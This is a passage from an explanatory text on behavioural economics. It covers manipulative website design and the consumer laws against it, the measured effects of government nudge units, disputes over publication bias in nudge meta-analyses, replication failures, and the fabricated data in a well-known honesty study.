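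Larger claims have not held up well. Paul Ferraro and J. Dustin Tracy (2022) pooled the studies and found an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations in the laboratory but only 0.02 in real workplaces, with signs of publication bias in the laboratory results. Lamar Pierce, Alex Rees-Jones and Charlotte Blank randomly chose which of 294 car dealerships received their sales bonuses in advance. They found that prepayment reduced sales by about 5%, whereas the factory study had found a small gain. They estimated the lost revenue at $45 million over four months and attributed it partly to dealers gaming the targets.

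Published company results are probably a flattering selection. Firms choose what to release, except for a few programmes that outsiders have evaluated, such as utilities' home energy reports. They have little reason to reveal their successes to competitors or their failures to investors. Even firms that cooperate with researchers set conditions. Blake and colleagues reported only percentage changes, to protect StubHub's business information, and Einav and colleagues could not name the ten services they studied. Firms that publish also risk bad publicity. In 2014 Facebook published an experiment that had altered the mix of emotional posts shown to 689,003 users, and the public was furious, although the effect on what users wrote was tiny.

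### Testing manipulative design

A manipulative design, or dark pattern, is an interface that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021) tested how well such designs work on a large sample of American adults. After a survey about privacy, the researchers told participants they had been signed up for a paid identity-protection service, which did not exist. Participants could accept or decline it.

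| Design | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Plain choice between accepting and declining | 11.3% |
| Mild, such as "accept (recommended)" against "other options" | 25.8% |
| Aggressive, adding several screens of delay and warnings | 41.9% |

The aggressive version made people noticeably angry but the mild one did not, so a company that cares about its reputation might well prefer the mild one. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. Raising the price of the service made no detectable difference with either design.

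In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the designs separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to declining worked best, while messages telling people to act now had no measurable effect. This last finding is consistent with Qubit's result for countdown timers. A 1.5% increase on an acceptance rate of 11% would be less than a fifth of a percentage point, which is too small to detect in an experiment with a few thousand people.

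The designs are common outside the laboratory. Arunesh Mathur and colleagues (2019) wrote a program to search about 11,000 shopping websites and found manipulative designs on 11% of them. Of these sites, 183 used plainly deceptive messages, such as countdown timers that restarted after reaching zero. The program read only text and did not complete purchases, so it must have missed many designs.

### The law in the United States

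A 2010 American law already requires online sellers to disclose subscription terms clearly, get the customer's consent and provide a simple way to cancel. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, used it against Amazon, alleging that the company had signed people up for its Prime membership without their proper consent and then made them go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. Amazon's staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. The FTC also cited internal messages, including one in which an employee called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world".

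In September 2025, a few days into the trial, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. It must also show a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling as easy as joining.

The FTC had less success with a general rule. In October 2024 it adopted a "click to cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make leaving a subscription as simple as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025, just before its main provisions were due to take effect. The FTC must do a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives for any rule that would affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* explains that the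 FTC had not done one for this rule.

The FTC restarted its rulemaking on 11 March 2026, but it published only a list of questions. One was whether a new rule is necessary, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). The original 1973 rule is back in force. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* notes that it covers only plans in which a company announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer refuses, as book clubs used to do. Some local governments have acted without the FTC. Bode reports in *click to cancel* that New York City adopted its own click-to-cancel rules in July 2026.

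Since May 2025, an FTC rule has required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term accommodation to include compulsory fees in any price they show. This bans the version of StubHub's website that brought in more revenue in its experiment, which showed fees only at checkout. Sellers who show the full price upfront are also no longer at a disadvantage, because their competitors must do the same. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., had already sued StubHub in August 2024 over hidden fees and countdown timers, according to Deceptive Design, a campaign website.

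### The law in Britain and the European Union

Britain passed a broader law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, in 2024. Since April 2025 it has banned sellers from leaving compulsory fees out of the first price they show, and the competition regulator can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. The Act's subscription rules require sellers to send reminders before a free trial ends and at regular intervals afterwards, provide an easy way to cancel, and offer a second cooling-off period after some renewals. In 2025 the government postponed these rules from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest. It had estimated that people in Britain spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want.

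A reminder may achieve less than the figure suggests, because a customer can ignore it and go on paying. Einav and colleagues simulated a stricter rule, under which a subscription ends every six months unless the customer actively renews it. Even this rule removed only 45% to 48% of the extra revenue from inertia. In their model of forgetful customers, a service that would earn $100 if subscribers were fully attentive earns $187, and would still earn about $148 under the six-month rule. The rule would also cause some people to lose a service they wanted.

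The European Union prohibits manipulative design on online platforms under Article 25 of its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Act, partly because X gave its blue "verified" tick to anyone who paid, which could mislead users about who was behind an account. However, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 25 covers only platforms, not ordinary online shops, and excludes anything already covered by the EU's older laws on unfair selling and data protection.

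On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to close that gap with a Digital Fairness Act. It would ban deceptive and manipulative interfaces for every trader that sells to consumers in the EU. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the practices banned in all circumstances would include false claims of low stock, pre-ticked boxes and repeated pop-ups. A free trial could turn into a paid subscription only if the customer actively agreed, which would reverse the default. Sellers would have to provide a termination button and send reminders before renewal. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

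None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only twelve months after the Act came into force. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the Commission's proposed power to add new designs to the banned list without passing another law, because designers will look for ways around any fixed list. They object that the power would not cover tricks used offline.

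### AI agents that buy and sell for people

Sibony and colleagues leave open how well the proposal would protect people who use AI agents. An agent that reads all the small print should be harder to catch with a hidden fee or a countdown timer. But it follows its owner's instructions, which can carry the owner's habits into the deal. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other as buyers and sellers. Results varied widely depending on who had written the instructions, and some of the variation followed that person's traits, although nobody had told the agents about them. People also differed in how well they could instruct an agent, which gives the less skilled a new way to lose money. The experiment covered only price bargaining and did not test whether agents would cancel subscriptions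 that their owners forget.

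## Government nudge units since 2010 and the size of their effects

Governments took up the same techniques after Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published *Nudge* in 2008. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that keeps every option available and barely changes their prices. Enrolling employees in a pension they can leave and telling taxpayers by letter that most people have already paid are both nudges. A sugar tax is not a nudge, because it changes a price.

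Nudges appealed to politicians because they were cheap and rarely needed a new law. In 2010 the British government set up the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) in the Cabinet Office, on condition that it would close after two years unless it had saved at least ten times its cost. The press called it the nudge unit, and the name now covers any team in or near government that designs and tests nudges. In 2014 BIT became a company owned jointly by the government, its staff and the innovation charity Nesta, and in 2021 Nesta bought the rest.

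In 2015 President Obama told American federal agencies to apply behavioural science to their programmes and, where possible, to test the results. The Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) started work that year to help them. BIT opened a North American office at about the same time and went on to work with more than 50 American cities. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) cites an OECD count of over 200 nudge units worldwide by 2017.

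OES still operates, in reduced form, as a division of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. GSA's *Capacity Assessment for Evaluation and Evidence Building* (2025) draws on interviews with 13 of the agency's staff in March and April 2025, during a reorganisation. They said they valued evidence but had little time for anything beyond their legal duties after staff cuts. One had noticed colleagues avoiding OES because they feared it would judge their programmes. OES completed 21 evaluations of GSA programmes between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, of which only four measured outcomes or impact and 13 were descriptive.

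### How a trial works

In the best-known British trial, reported by Hallsworth, List and colleagues in 2017, the tax authority added different sentences to its reminder letters for late income tax. The most effective addition told people that nine in ten taxpayers pay on time and that they were in the small minority who had not. It raised the share who paid within about three weeks by roughly 5 percentage points, at no extra cost.

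American cities ran similar trials with BIT's North American office. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) describes the usual steps, with a letter about unpaid traffic fines as one example. A city official and a behavioural scientist first agreed on an outcome, which for this letter was the share of recipients who made a payment within three months. They also checked that enough people would receive the letter and that the city could keep using the new version if it worked.

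City staff, including lawyers and communications officers, then helped to design the trial, so legal and political objections came up before it began. The team wrote down its hypotheses and evaluation plan. It randomly assigned people to get either the usual letter or a simplified one. Afterwards BIT gave the city a short report and presented the results to city leaders. BIT's advice was free, but the city paid for its own staff time and postage.

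A trial with more recipients can detect a smaller effect. Suppose 17% of drivers pay after getting the old letter. If 10,000 drivers receive each version of the letter, a difference of about 1 percentage point is statistically significant. If only 484 receive each version, the difference has to be nearly 5 points.

### The full record of two units

Those group sizes are typical of nudge trials in government and in academic journals respectively. DellaVigna and Linos could compare the two kinds of trial because OES and BIT's North American office gave them the results of every trial the two units had run from 2015 to July 2019. The collection had no publication bias because it included the 87% of trials that researchers had never written up as papers.

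DellaVigna and Linos kept the 126 randomised trials that had a clear control group, offered no money and measured a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got vaccinated. They left out changes to defaults, which only one trial had tested. For comparison, they used the same rules to select 26 published trials from two earlier reviews.

| | Nudge units | Academic journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 126 | 26 |
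| Nudges tested | 241 | 74 |
| People | 23.5 million | 505,000 |
| Took the action without a nudge | 17.3% | 26.0% |
| Average effect, percentage points | +1.4 | +8.7 |
| Average effect, relative increase | 8.0% | 33.4% |
| Median effect, percentage points | +0.5 | +4.1 |
| Median number of people per nudge | 10,006 | 484 |

About 187 of every 1,000 people who received an average government nudge took the intended action, compared with 173 who would have done so anyway. The gain is small, but rewording a letter that is already being sent costs almost nothing. A few large successes, including reminders to pay sewer bills, raise the average, and half of the nudges added 5 or fewer people per 1,000. Some backfired, as when a city redesigned a web page to attract applicants to a city board and received fewer.

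The journal average also depends on a few extreme results. The three behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada singled out a paper in which telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same apparently raised the organic share from 25% to 76%. The researchers had not assigned shoppers at random to the control group. Without that paper, the journal average falls from 8.7 points to 6.4.

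### Why the journals report larger effects

DellaVigna and Linos attribute the larger effects in published papers mainly to publication bias, which inflates results most when the groups are small, as they were in the journal studies. The strongest result was just above the threshold for significance in nine of the published papers and just below it in only two. The nudge units' records show no such jump.

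DellaVigna and Linos estimate from this pattern that trials with no significant result were one-tenth as likely to be written up and published. They calculate that the journal average would be 3.9 points instead of 8.7 without that selection, although this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.9. Selective publication would then account for about 70% of the gap between journals and nudge units. In their 2020 working paper, they had said it could account for the entire gap.

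Most of the remaining gap comes from the kinds of nudge tested. More than a quarter of the nudges in journals involved meeting people in person, and these had an average effect of 14.8 points. Governments mostly sent letters, postcards and emails. Involving academics made no difference, since the OES trials that professors helped to run had an average effect of only 1.0 point.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the results. The median academic expected government nudges to have a 4-point effect, while the median practitioner expected 1.95. Academics who had formed their expectations from journals were evidently too optimistic, and would have recruited too few people for any trials they planned on that basis.

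Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, offer another explanation. They analysed 123 trials, about half of them academic, and found larger effects when researchers measured the outcome narrowly, for example by counting vaccinations at one clinic over a few days. With a narrow measure, the estimated effect includes people who would otherwise have been vaccinated elsewhere or a little later.

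They could test this directly with a trial of text-message reminders for Covid-19 vaccination that the healthcare provider UCLA Health had sent its patients. Within four weeks, the reminders had raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 2.8 percentage points. The increase was 1.0 point when vaccinations anywhere in California were counted, and after eight weeks it was 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Earlier vaccination is still useful in an epidemic, but a health department that expected 28 extra vaccinations per 1,000 messages would have greatly overestimated the lasting effect. The British tax result should be read with the same caution, because a count after three weeks includes people who would have paid in the fourth week anyway.

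Saccardo and colleagues also found that nudges had smaller effects when few people were inclined to act. The vaccination reminders had less effect on patients who had not had a recent flu jab. A reminder can help someone who has forgotten, but it gives someone who doesn't want the vaccine little reason to get it. The comparison across 123 trials is only a correlation, since the trials differ in many ways, but the vaccination data are hard to explain otherwise.

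### What cities did with the results

DellaVigna, Linos and Woojin Kim contacted the 30 cities that had run 73 of the BIT trials and asked whether they were still using the nudges. The cities had adopted the nudges from only 27% of the trials.

Whether a city adopted a nudge depended surprisingly little on the results of its trial. Cities adopted the nudge in 30% of the trials where it had clearly worked, and in 25% of those where it appeared to have made things worse. Adoption seemed more likely when the effect was larger, but with so few trials that could have been chance. Of the 15 officials who said they remembered the results, 14 described them correctly, so forgetfulness was not the problem either.

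A city's decision to keep a nudge depended on whether it had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities kept the nudge in 14 of 21 cases where they had, but in only 6 of 52 where the trial had introduced a new message. City departments seem to be as prone to inertia as employees who never change their pension contributions. A department that sends a letter about fines every month only has to change the template, but a new letter needs someone to organise it. Cities that dropped a new message sent nothing in its place, and the pattern was the same for emails, which cost nothing to send.

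DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that adopting every effective nudge would have improved the cities' outcomes by an average of 2.70 points. The cities gained 0.89 points, about a third of that. When asked what would help most, city employees chose having senior officials make adoption a priority, ahead of money, training or stronger evidence.

### The dispute over the average nudge

In January 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published a much broader meta-analysis of 447 effects from 212 publications. The average effect size, after the paper was corrected, was d = 0.43. In a trial where 17.3% of people act without a nudge, an effect of that size would raise the share by about 16 percentage points, more than ten times the average rise in the nudge units' trials.

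Bakdash and Marusich (2022) responded in the same journal that July with *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*. They pointed out that the published effects stop abruptly near zero, as they would if researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished. A few very large effects also raised the average, so 63% of the effects were below it.

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate what the average effect of nudges would be without publication bias. They combined several statistical models, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. Some of the models test for a surplus of significant results, and others test whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, which is another sign of the bias.

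| Type of nudge | Unadjusted d | Adjusted d | Adjusted d, most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Barnabás Szászi and colleagues, using a different correction, also got an average of about zero.

Maier and colleagues gave their paper a title that was easy to misread. For nudges as a whole, their analysis favoured neither an effect nor the absence of one. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. They later wrote, in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, that with hindsight they would have called the paper "No Overall Evidence".

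### Whether an average means anything

Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who write the blog Data Colada, objected to both the 0.43 and the corrections. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up the studies behind the largest and smallest effects for reminders and for food.

The largest effect of a reminder, d = 1.18, came from text messages telling teenagers when to go to bed. The messages had no detectable effect across all 46 teenagers, but the meta-analysis included only the result for the 20 who were white. The smallest came from a Danish canteen, where 4 of 37 students chose a vegetarian meal when it was labelled dish of the day, compared with 7 of 47 when it was not.

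For food, the largest effect was d = 3.08, from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more. Barbara Rolls, who ran that study, told the bloggers that her laboratory "does not work on nudging". The smallest effect was −0.24, from an online survey in which fewer people chose a vegetarian dish when the menu listed such dishes separately. The researchers had expected that result, so it isn't clearly a failure. The average of these two effects, 1.42, would not help anyone design a menu.

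Simmons and colleagues compare this to averaging the heights of two buildings, one two storeys high and the other two metres high, and concluding that the average is two. They also doubt that the true average effect could be zero, because some nudges, such as organ-donor defaults, plainly change what people choose, and others would have to backfire badly to cancel them out.

Maier and colleagues replied that an average helps in judging a single surprising result. Most people would trust a restaurant that averages 4.7 stars over 200 reviews more than one with two five-star reviews, because they assume the second was lucky. By the same reasoning, Maier and colleagues would reduce the estimate for the bedtime messages from 1.18 to about 0.07. They also calculated that only 21.5% of the nudges in the collection have a true effect above 0.3.

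That is a good reason to distrust the bedtime result, but the overall average is still not a useful forecast for a particular policy. Someone rewriting a tax letter should look at trials of tax letters. The average is more relevant to a minister deciding whether to fund a nudge unit at all, though the units' own records are a better guide because the average includes studies on topics such as pasta portions.

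### Missing failures, or few failures

In September 2026 the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack questioned how the critics had arrived at an average effect near zero. In *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, published on Replication Index, he notes that 91% of the effects collected by Mertens and colleagues are positive, and that the models can produce a zero average only on the assumption that a great many negative results are missing.

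Suppose journals contain 100 results, 91 positive and 9 negative. The models assume that the true effects of nudges follow a bell curve, with as many above the average as below it. If the average is zero, there should be about as many negative results as positive ones, so roughly 80 negative results must be unpublished. But the true effects may be lopsided, with most nudges doing very little, a few doing a lot, and hardly any backfiring. The journals would then look much the same, and few results need be missing. Schimmack argues that the published results alone can't show which account is right.

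Schimmack therefore estimates the average effect among nudges that work in the intended direction. The model used by Maier and colleagues implies an average of 0.26, and the other correction implies 0.44. Schimmack's own method, which does not assume a bell curve, gives 0.37, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.60. He finds no clear evidence that researchers held back positive but non-significant results, although his estimates are too imprecise to rule this out.

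These figures are larger partly because they leave out the nudges that backfire, and a government can't know in advance which nudges will. Schimmack's criticism of the bell curve is stronger, and the nudge units' records support it. Those records are complete, at least three-quarters of the estimated effects in them are positive, and the average effect is nearly three times the median. This pattern looks much more like many small effects and a few large ones than an even spread around zero.

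But the same records don't support an average d of 0.43. A rise from 17.3% to 18.7% is a d of about 0.04, the same as Maier and colleagues' adjusted estimate. That estimate seems about right for the letters and emails that governments send, even if one of its assumptions is wrong.

### Later reviews

Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes an analysis that pooled 14 meta-analyses of nudging, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. It found a small positive average effect that could not be distinguished from zero after correction for publication bias. Most of the 14 meta-analyses were of low or critically low quality, and pooling them does not correct their flaws.

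Tim Kaiser and colleagues did a similar analysis of a wider range of methods, including incentives. In a paper listed in New Economics Papers' *Nudge and Boosting* (2025), they estimate a corrected average effect of 0.063, with wide variation.

In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 studies of attempts to change household and individual behaviour, such as energy use, water use and recycling. Most attempts used information, comparisons with other people or appeals, and none offered money. The average benefit was d = 0.09 before correction and zero after it, with the evidence favouring zero by more than 60 to 1.

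That confidence rests almost entirely on one method, which uses the way effects shrink as studies get larger to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. The method is misleading if small studies really do have larger effects, for instance because the researchers spoke to people face to face. When Hardaker and colleagues left it out, the average was 0.06 and the evidence was inconclusive. For the 11 estimates that the original reviewers had classed as nudges, the corrected average was 0.17, with a plausible range from zero to 0.45. The climate study is therefore good evidence against large effects from information campaigns, but provides little evidence about changes to defaults.

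Even a large average effect can be a poor predictor of how well a new nudge will work. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a 2026 review, pooled 37 studies of nudges that prompt clinicians to talk to patients about the care they want. On average, the nudges multiplied the odds of such a conversation by about four, but results varied so much that a new nudge of this kind could plausibly cut the odds by more than half or multiply them by 47. None of the randomised trials in the review had a low risk of bias.

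### Which nudges work most reliably

DellaVigna and Linos also sorted the nudges by technique. Many nudges combine several techniques and so count in more than one row.

| Technique | Nudge units, average effect in points | Journals, average effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Choice design, such as asking for an active choice | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| Reminders and planning prompts | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Personal motivation, such as personalised letters | 1.8 | 9.6 |
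| Framing and formatting | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| Simplification and information | 1.2 | 16.3 |
| Social cues, such as what other people do | 0.9 | 13.8 |

Choice design stands out because its effect is large in both columns. It still added about 6 points after DellaVigna and Linos allowed for the policy area, the means of communication and other differences, and no other technique made a clear difference. The government figure comes from only 12 trials, so its exact size is uncertain. But it agrees with the results of Maier and colleagues, who found that only nudges that changed the structure of a choice still had a noticeable effect after correction.

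Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of d = 0.68, though the effects varied widely. The two American units rarely got to test defaults, because an agency can usually reword a letter more easily than it can change what happens to people who ignore it. Their average effect of 1.4 percentage points therefore largely leaves out what is probably the strongest technique. However, a default can change people's first decision more than it changes the final outcome, as happened with pension savings and organ donations.

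Reminders are a reasonable second choice, at least for people who already intend to act, provided that someone checks whether they increase action or only make it happen sooner. Messages about what other people do seem less effective than their reputation suggests. They had the smallest average effect in the nudge units' trials, despite the success of the British tax letter. In health, the 2025 review *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* found too many positive results among the least precise studies, a common sign of publication bias.

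In their meta-analysis *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) found that telling people about a nudge did not weaken its effect on their behaviour, although they call for research on a more diverse range of nudges.

Any ranking of techniques is provisional. In the analysis Stehlík describes, no feature reliably separated successful nudges from unsuccessful ones. Most researchers have tested one nudge in one place, so they can't tell whether a good result came from the nudge or from the setting. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Generalizability choice architecture interventions*, recommend systematically testing nudges across different groups of people, settings and outcomes to learn when and where they work.

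## Replication failures and fabricated data since 2011

Publication bias made nudges look stronger than they are, but in 2011 psychologists began to worry that some of their field's famous findings reflected no real effect. That year Daryl Bem used the field's ordinary methods in nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. The three researchers who later started Data Colada then showed how easily such results can arise. Suppose researchers measure two outcomes instead of one, add participants if the first batch doesn't produce a significant result, and choose whether to drop a condition or adjust for sex after trying it both ways. If they report only the analysis that produces a significant result, they will find one about 61% of the time when there is no real effect, instead of 5%.

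The obvious check is to run the study again with new people, after publishing the plan so that nobody can pick the analysis afterwards.

### Retesting economics

In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) retested the most important result from each of 18 papers. These were all the papers published in two leading journals between 2011 and 2014 that reported a laboratory experiment comparing separate groups of people. Each retest had enough participants to have at least a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it was as large as first reported. If all the original results had been accurate, 16 or 17 should have replicated. Eleven did (61%), and the effects in the retests averaged 66% of their original size.

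In the Retraction Watch article *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds*, Colin Camerer said that of the seven studies that did not replicate, four had clearly failed and three were near misses. One near miss was Ericson and Fuster's finding that people are keener to keep an item when they expect to keep it, which fell short of the significance threshold by less than a percentage point. The gold-mine experiment, in which a better description of the asset shrank bubbles, did replicate.

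Results with stronger original evidence were more likely to replicate. Chance alone would have produced each of eight results less than one time in a hundred, and seven of those replicated, compared with only four of the other ten.

Economics looked better than psychology, where an earlier project had replicated 36% of 97 positive findings from journals. But with only 18 studies, the true rate for economics experiments like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Bob Reed, an economist who co-founded a website on replication, also doubted how much anyone could learn from 18 papers in the best journals about the thousands published elsewhere.

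Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, and 49% replicated. The median effect size, measured as a correlation from 0 to 1, was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications. Psychology, business and economics, the only three fields with more than 20 papers, had similar success rates of between 42.5% and 49%.

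Only 24 of the papers were in economics or finance, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Some were not laboratory experiments, and some replications used existing records instead of new participants. Laboratory economics may still be more reliable than psychology, but there is little evidence for it.

Replication rates also depend on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the data and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to judge confidently whether the replication succeeded.

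Economists and political scientists shared their data more often than researchers in other fields, according to a companion study described in the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Researchers repeated the original calculations and got exactly the published result for 77% of papers that had shared both data and code, but for only 11% of those whose data they had to reconstruct from public sources.

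Shared files are not always correct. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a large language model rerun the calculations from 4,452 economics papers. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, though a discrepancy need not change a paper's conclusion.

### Rerunning the classic anomalies

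The findings that made behavioural economics famous have replicated much better than those of the average paper. For their 2025 book, Thaler and Imas reran the main experiments behind its chapters with paid participants on Prolific, an online survey platform. They wanted to know whether the results would hold outside the original student groups, and whether people who had since read about an anomaly would still show it. They report that every experiment replicated, including those on preference reversals, the endowment effect, and the ultimatum and dictator games.

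In Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem, people read about a woman who was politically active as a student and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Thaler and Imas repeated the original analyses of market anomalies where possible, using only data from the years since publication. This is a stricter test, because nobody could have fitted the finding to data that did not yet exist. In a similar check left out of their book, they looked at the equity premium, the extra return on shares over bonds. Economists in the 1980s had put it at about 7 percentage points a year, when standard theory could explain less than 1. In the four decades since, it has been only about a point lower.

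However, Thaler and Imas were judging their own field, and they had chosen which findings to test. In an interview that Ritholtz published as *Transcript* (2026), Thaler said he had picked large effects for his columns, and that some would have failed if he had looked for "cute little things". The book also drops a few of the original columns, including one about the days and months when share prices tend to rise, which they left out because nobody had a behavioural explanation for the pattern. Many share-price patterns have faded since researchers published them, so the findings in that column might have failed too.

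Their explanations for the good results, which they set out in Chicago Booth's magazine, are only partly convincing. Large effects do replicate more often, as the 18 experiments suggest. But this is a reason to trust the famous findings, not small, surprising effects published recently.

They also credit the habit of publishing full instructions and data, which experimental economists started. Camerer and colleagues agree, and add that economists pay participants according to their choices and do not deceive them. These practices make it easier to repeat a study, but it is unclear whether they make the results more likely to be true, because economics had no clear lead among the 164 papers.

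The third explanation is that new studies usually repeat the old one first. Researchers studying what reduces bubbles, for instance, ran Smith's original market as their comparison group, so dozens of teams have replicated it incidentally. This safeguards popular designs well but can be slow. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues reported that proposers in the ultimatum game offer less if they have earned the role, for example by doing well in a quiz. Economists accepted this for over twenty years, until *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reported three experiments with more than 1,250 people, none of which reproduced the effect.

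### Ego depletion, priming and choice overload

Several ideas that popular books and business courses treat as behavioural economics came from psychology, and some of them have failed badly.

Ego depletion is the claim that self-control runs down with use. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues sat hungry students in front of fresh chocolate biscuits and told some of them to eat only radishes. Those students then gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who had been allowed the chocolate lasted 19. A 2010 review of similar experiments found an average effect of d = 0.62.

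In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same test of ego depletion, the theory that self-control uses up a limited stock of willpower, on 2,141 people and found an effect of d = 0.04. Baumeister objected that the task had not tired participants' self-control. Kathleen Vohs, who had long worked with him on the theory, then organised another test with more carefully chosen tasks. Its results, published in 2021, covered 36 laboratories and 3,531 people and showed an effect of d = 0.06. The true effect could still be 0.1, but not 0.6. These findings do not affect the case for present bias, because people can put too much weight on today even if willpower is not a limited stock.

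Priming means that one thing brings related things to mind. In its simple form it is real, as when the smell of cinnamon buns in an airport makes people want one. The bolder claim that a subtle cue changes behaviour without people noticing is more doubtful. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked down the corridor more slowly after working with words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) timed 120 people with infrared sensors and found no difference. In a second experiment people did walk more slowly, but only when the experimenters had been led to expect it.

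Vohs and colleagues reported in 2006 that money priming, or reminding people of money, made them less helpful and less willing to ask for help. Paul Lodder and colleagues (2019) analysed 246 money-priming experiments and found no detectable effect, on average, in those with a plan registered in advance. Kahneman, who had praised priming research in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, later said he had put too much faith in small studies.

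Choice overload is a harder case. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table with either 24 or 6 jams in a Californian grocery shop. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who stopped bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In the rational-choice model, extra options can't hurt unless looking through them is a burden.

Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) pooled 50 experiments on choice overload, with about 5,000 people, and found an average effect of almost zero. Unlike the ego depletion results, the individual effects varied widely, and more options clearly put people off in some experiments but helped in others. Alexander Chernev and colleagues (2015) argued that overload appears when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want, whereas someone who came in for raspberry jam is better off with 24 kinds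 on the shelf. This seems plausible, but they found the pattern in existing studies, so it needs testing in new experiments where researchers predict the direction of the effect beforehand. The evidence so far gives shops no good reason to expect that removing three-quarters of their jams will increase sales tenfold.

### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration before filling in a form instead of after. In one laboratory experiment, 37% of people who signed at the top overstated their score on a paid task, against 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In a field experiment with an American car insurer, customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom, even though higher mileage could raise their premiums.

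Moving the signature line to the start of a form costs nothing, which made it an ideal nudge, and governments tried it. An American federal agency reported collecting an extra $1.59 million in one quarter after it put a signature box at the start of a form on which suppliers declared their sales. In a Guatemalan trial with more than 600,000 taxpayers, however, an honesty declaration just before an online tax return made no difference to the tax they declared.

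The five researchers and two colleagues then retested the idea. In 2020 they published six new experiments with nearly 5,800 people, and signing at the top had no effect in any of them. They had also noticed that the two groups of customers in the insurance data differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed anything, which should not happen when chance decides who gets which form. They put the data online.

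In August 2021 Data Colada and a team of anonymous researchers published an analysis of that file. Normally many people drive a moderate distance in a year and a few drive a great deal. In this file, customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. About half of the starting mileages were in a different font, and each of these closely matched an entry in the first font, as if someone had copied the customers' records and added a small random number to each mileage. Lisa Shu and her four co-authors accepted that the data were fabricated, and the journal retracted their 2012 paper that September.

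None of this established who had fabricated the data. Ariely, a professor of psychology and behavioural economics at Duke University, had been the researcher in contact with the insurer. He denied fabricating anything and said the company had sent him the data in that form. In early 2024 he said that a three-year Duke investigation had concluded that the data were false but had found no evidence that he had falsified them or knowingly used false data.

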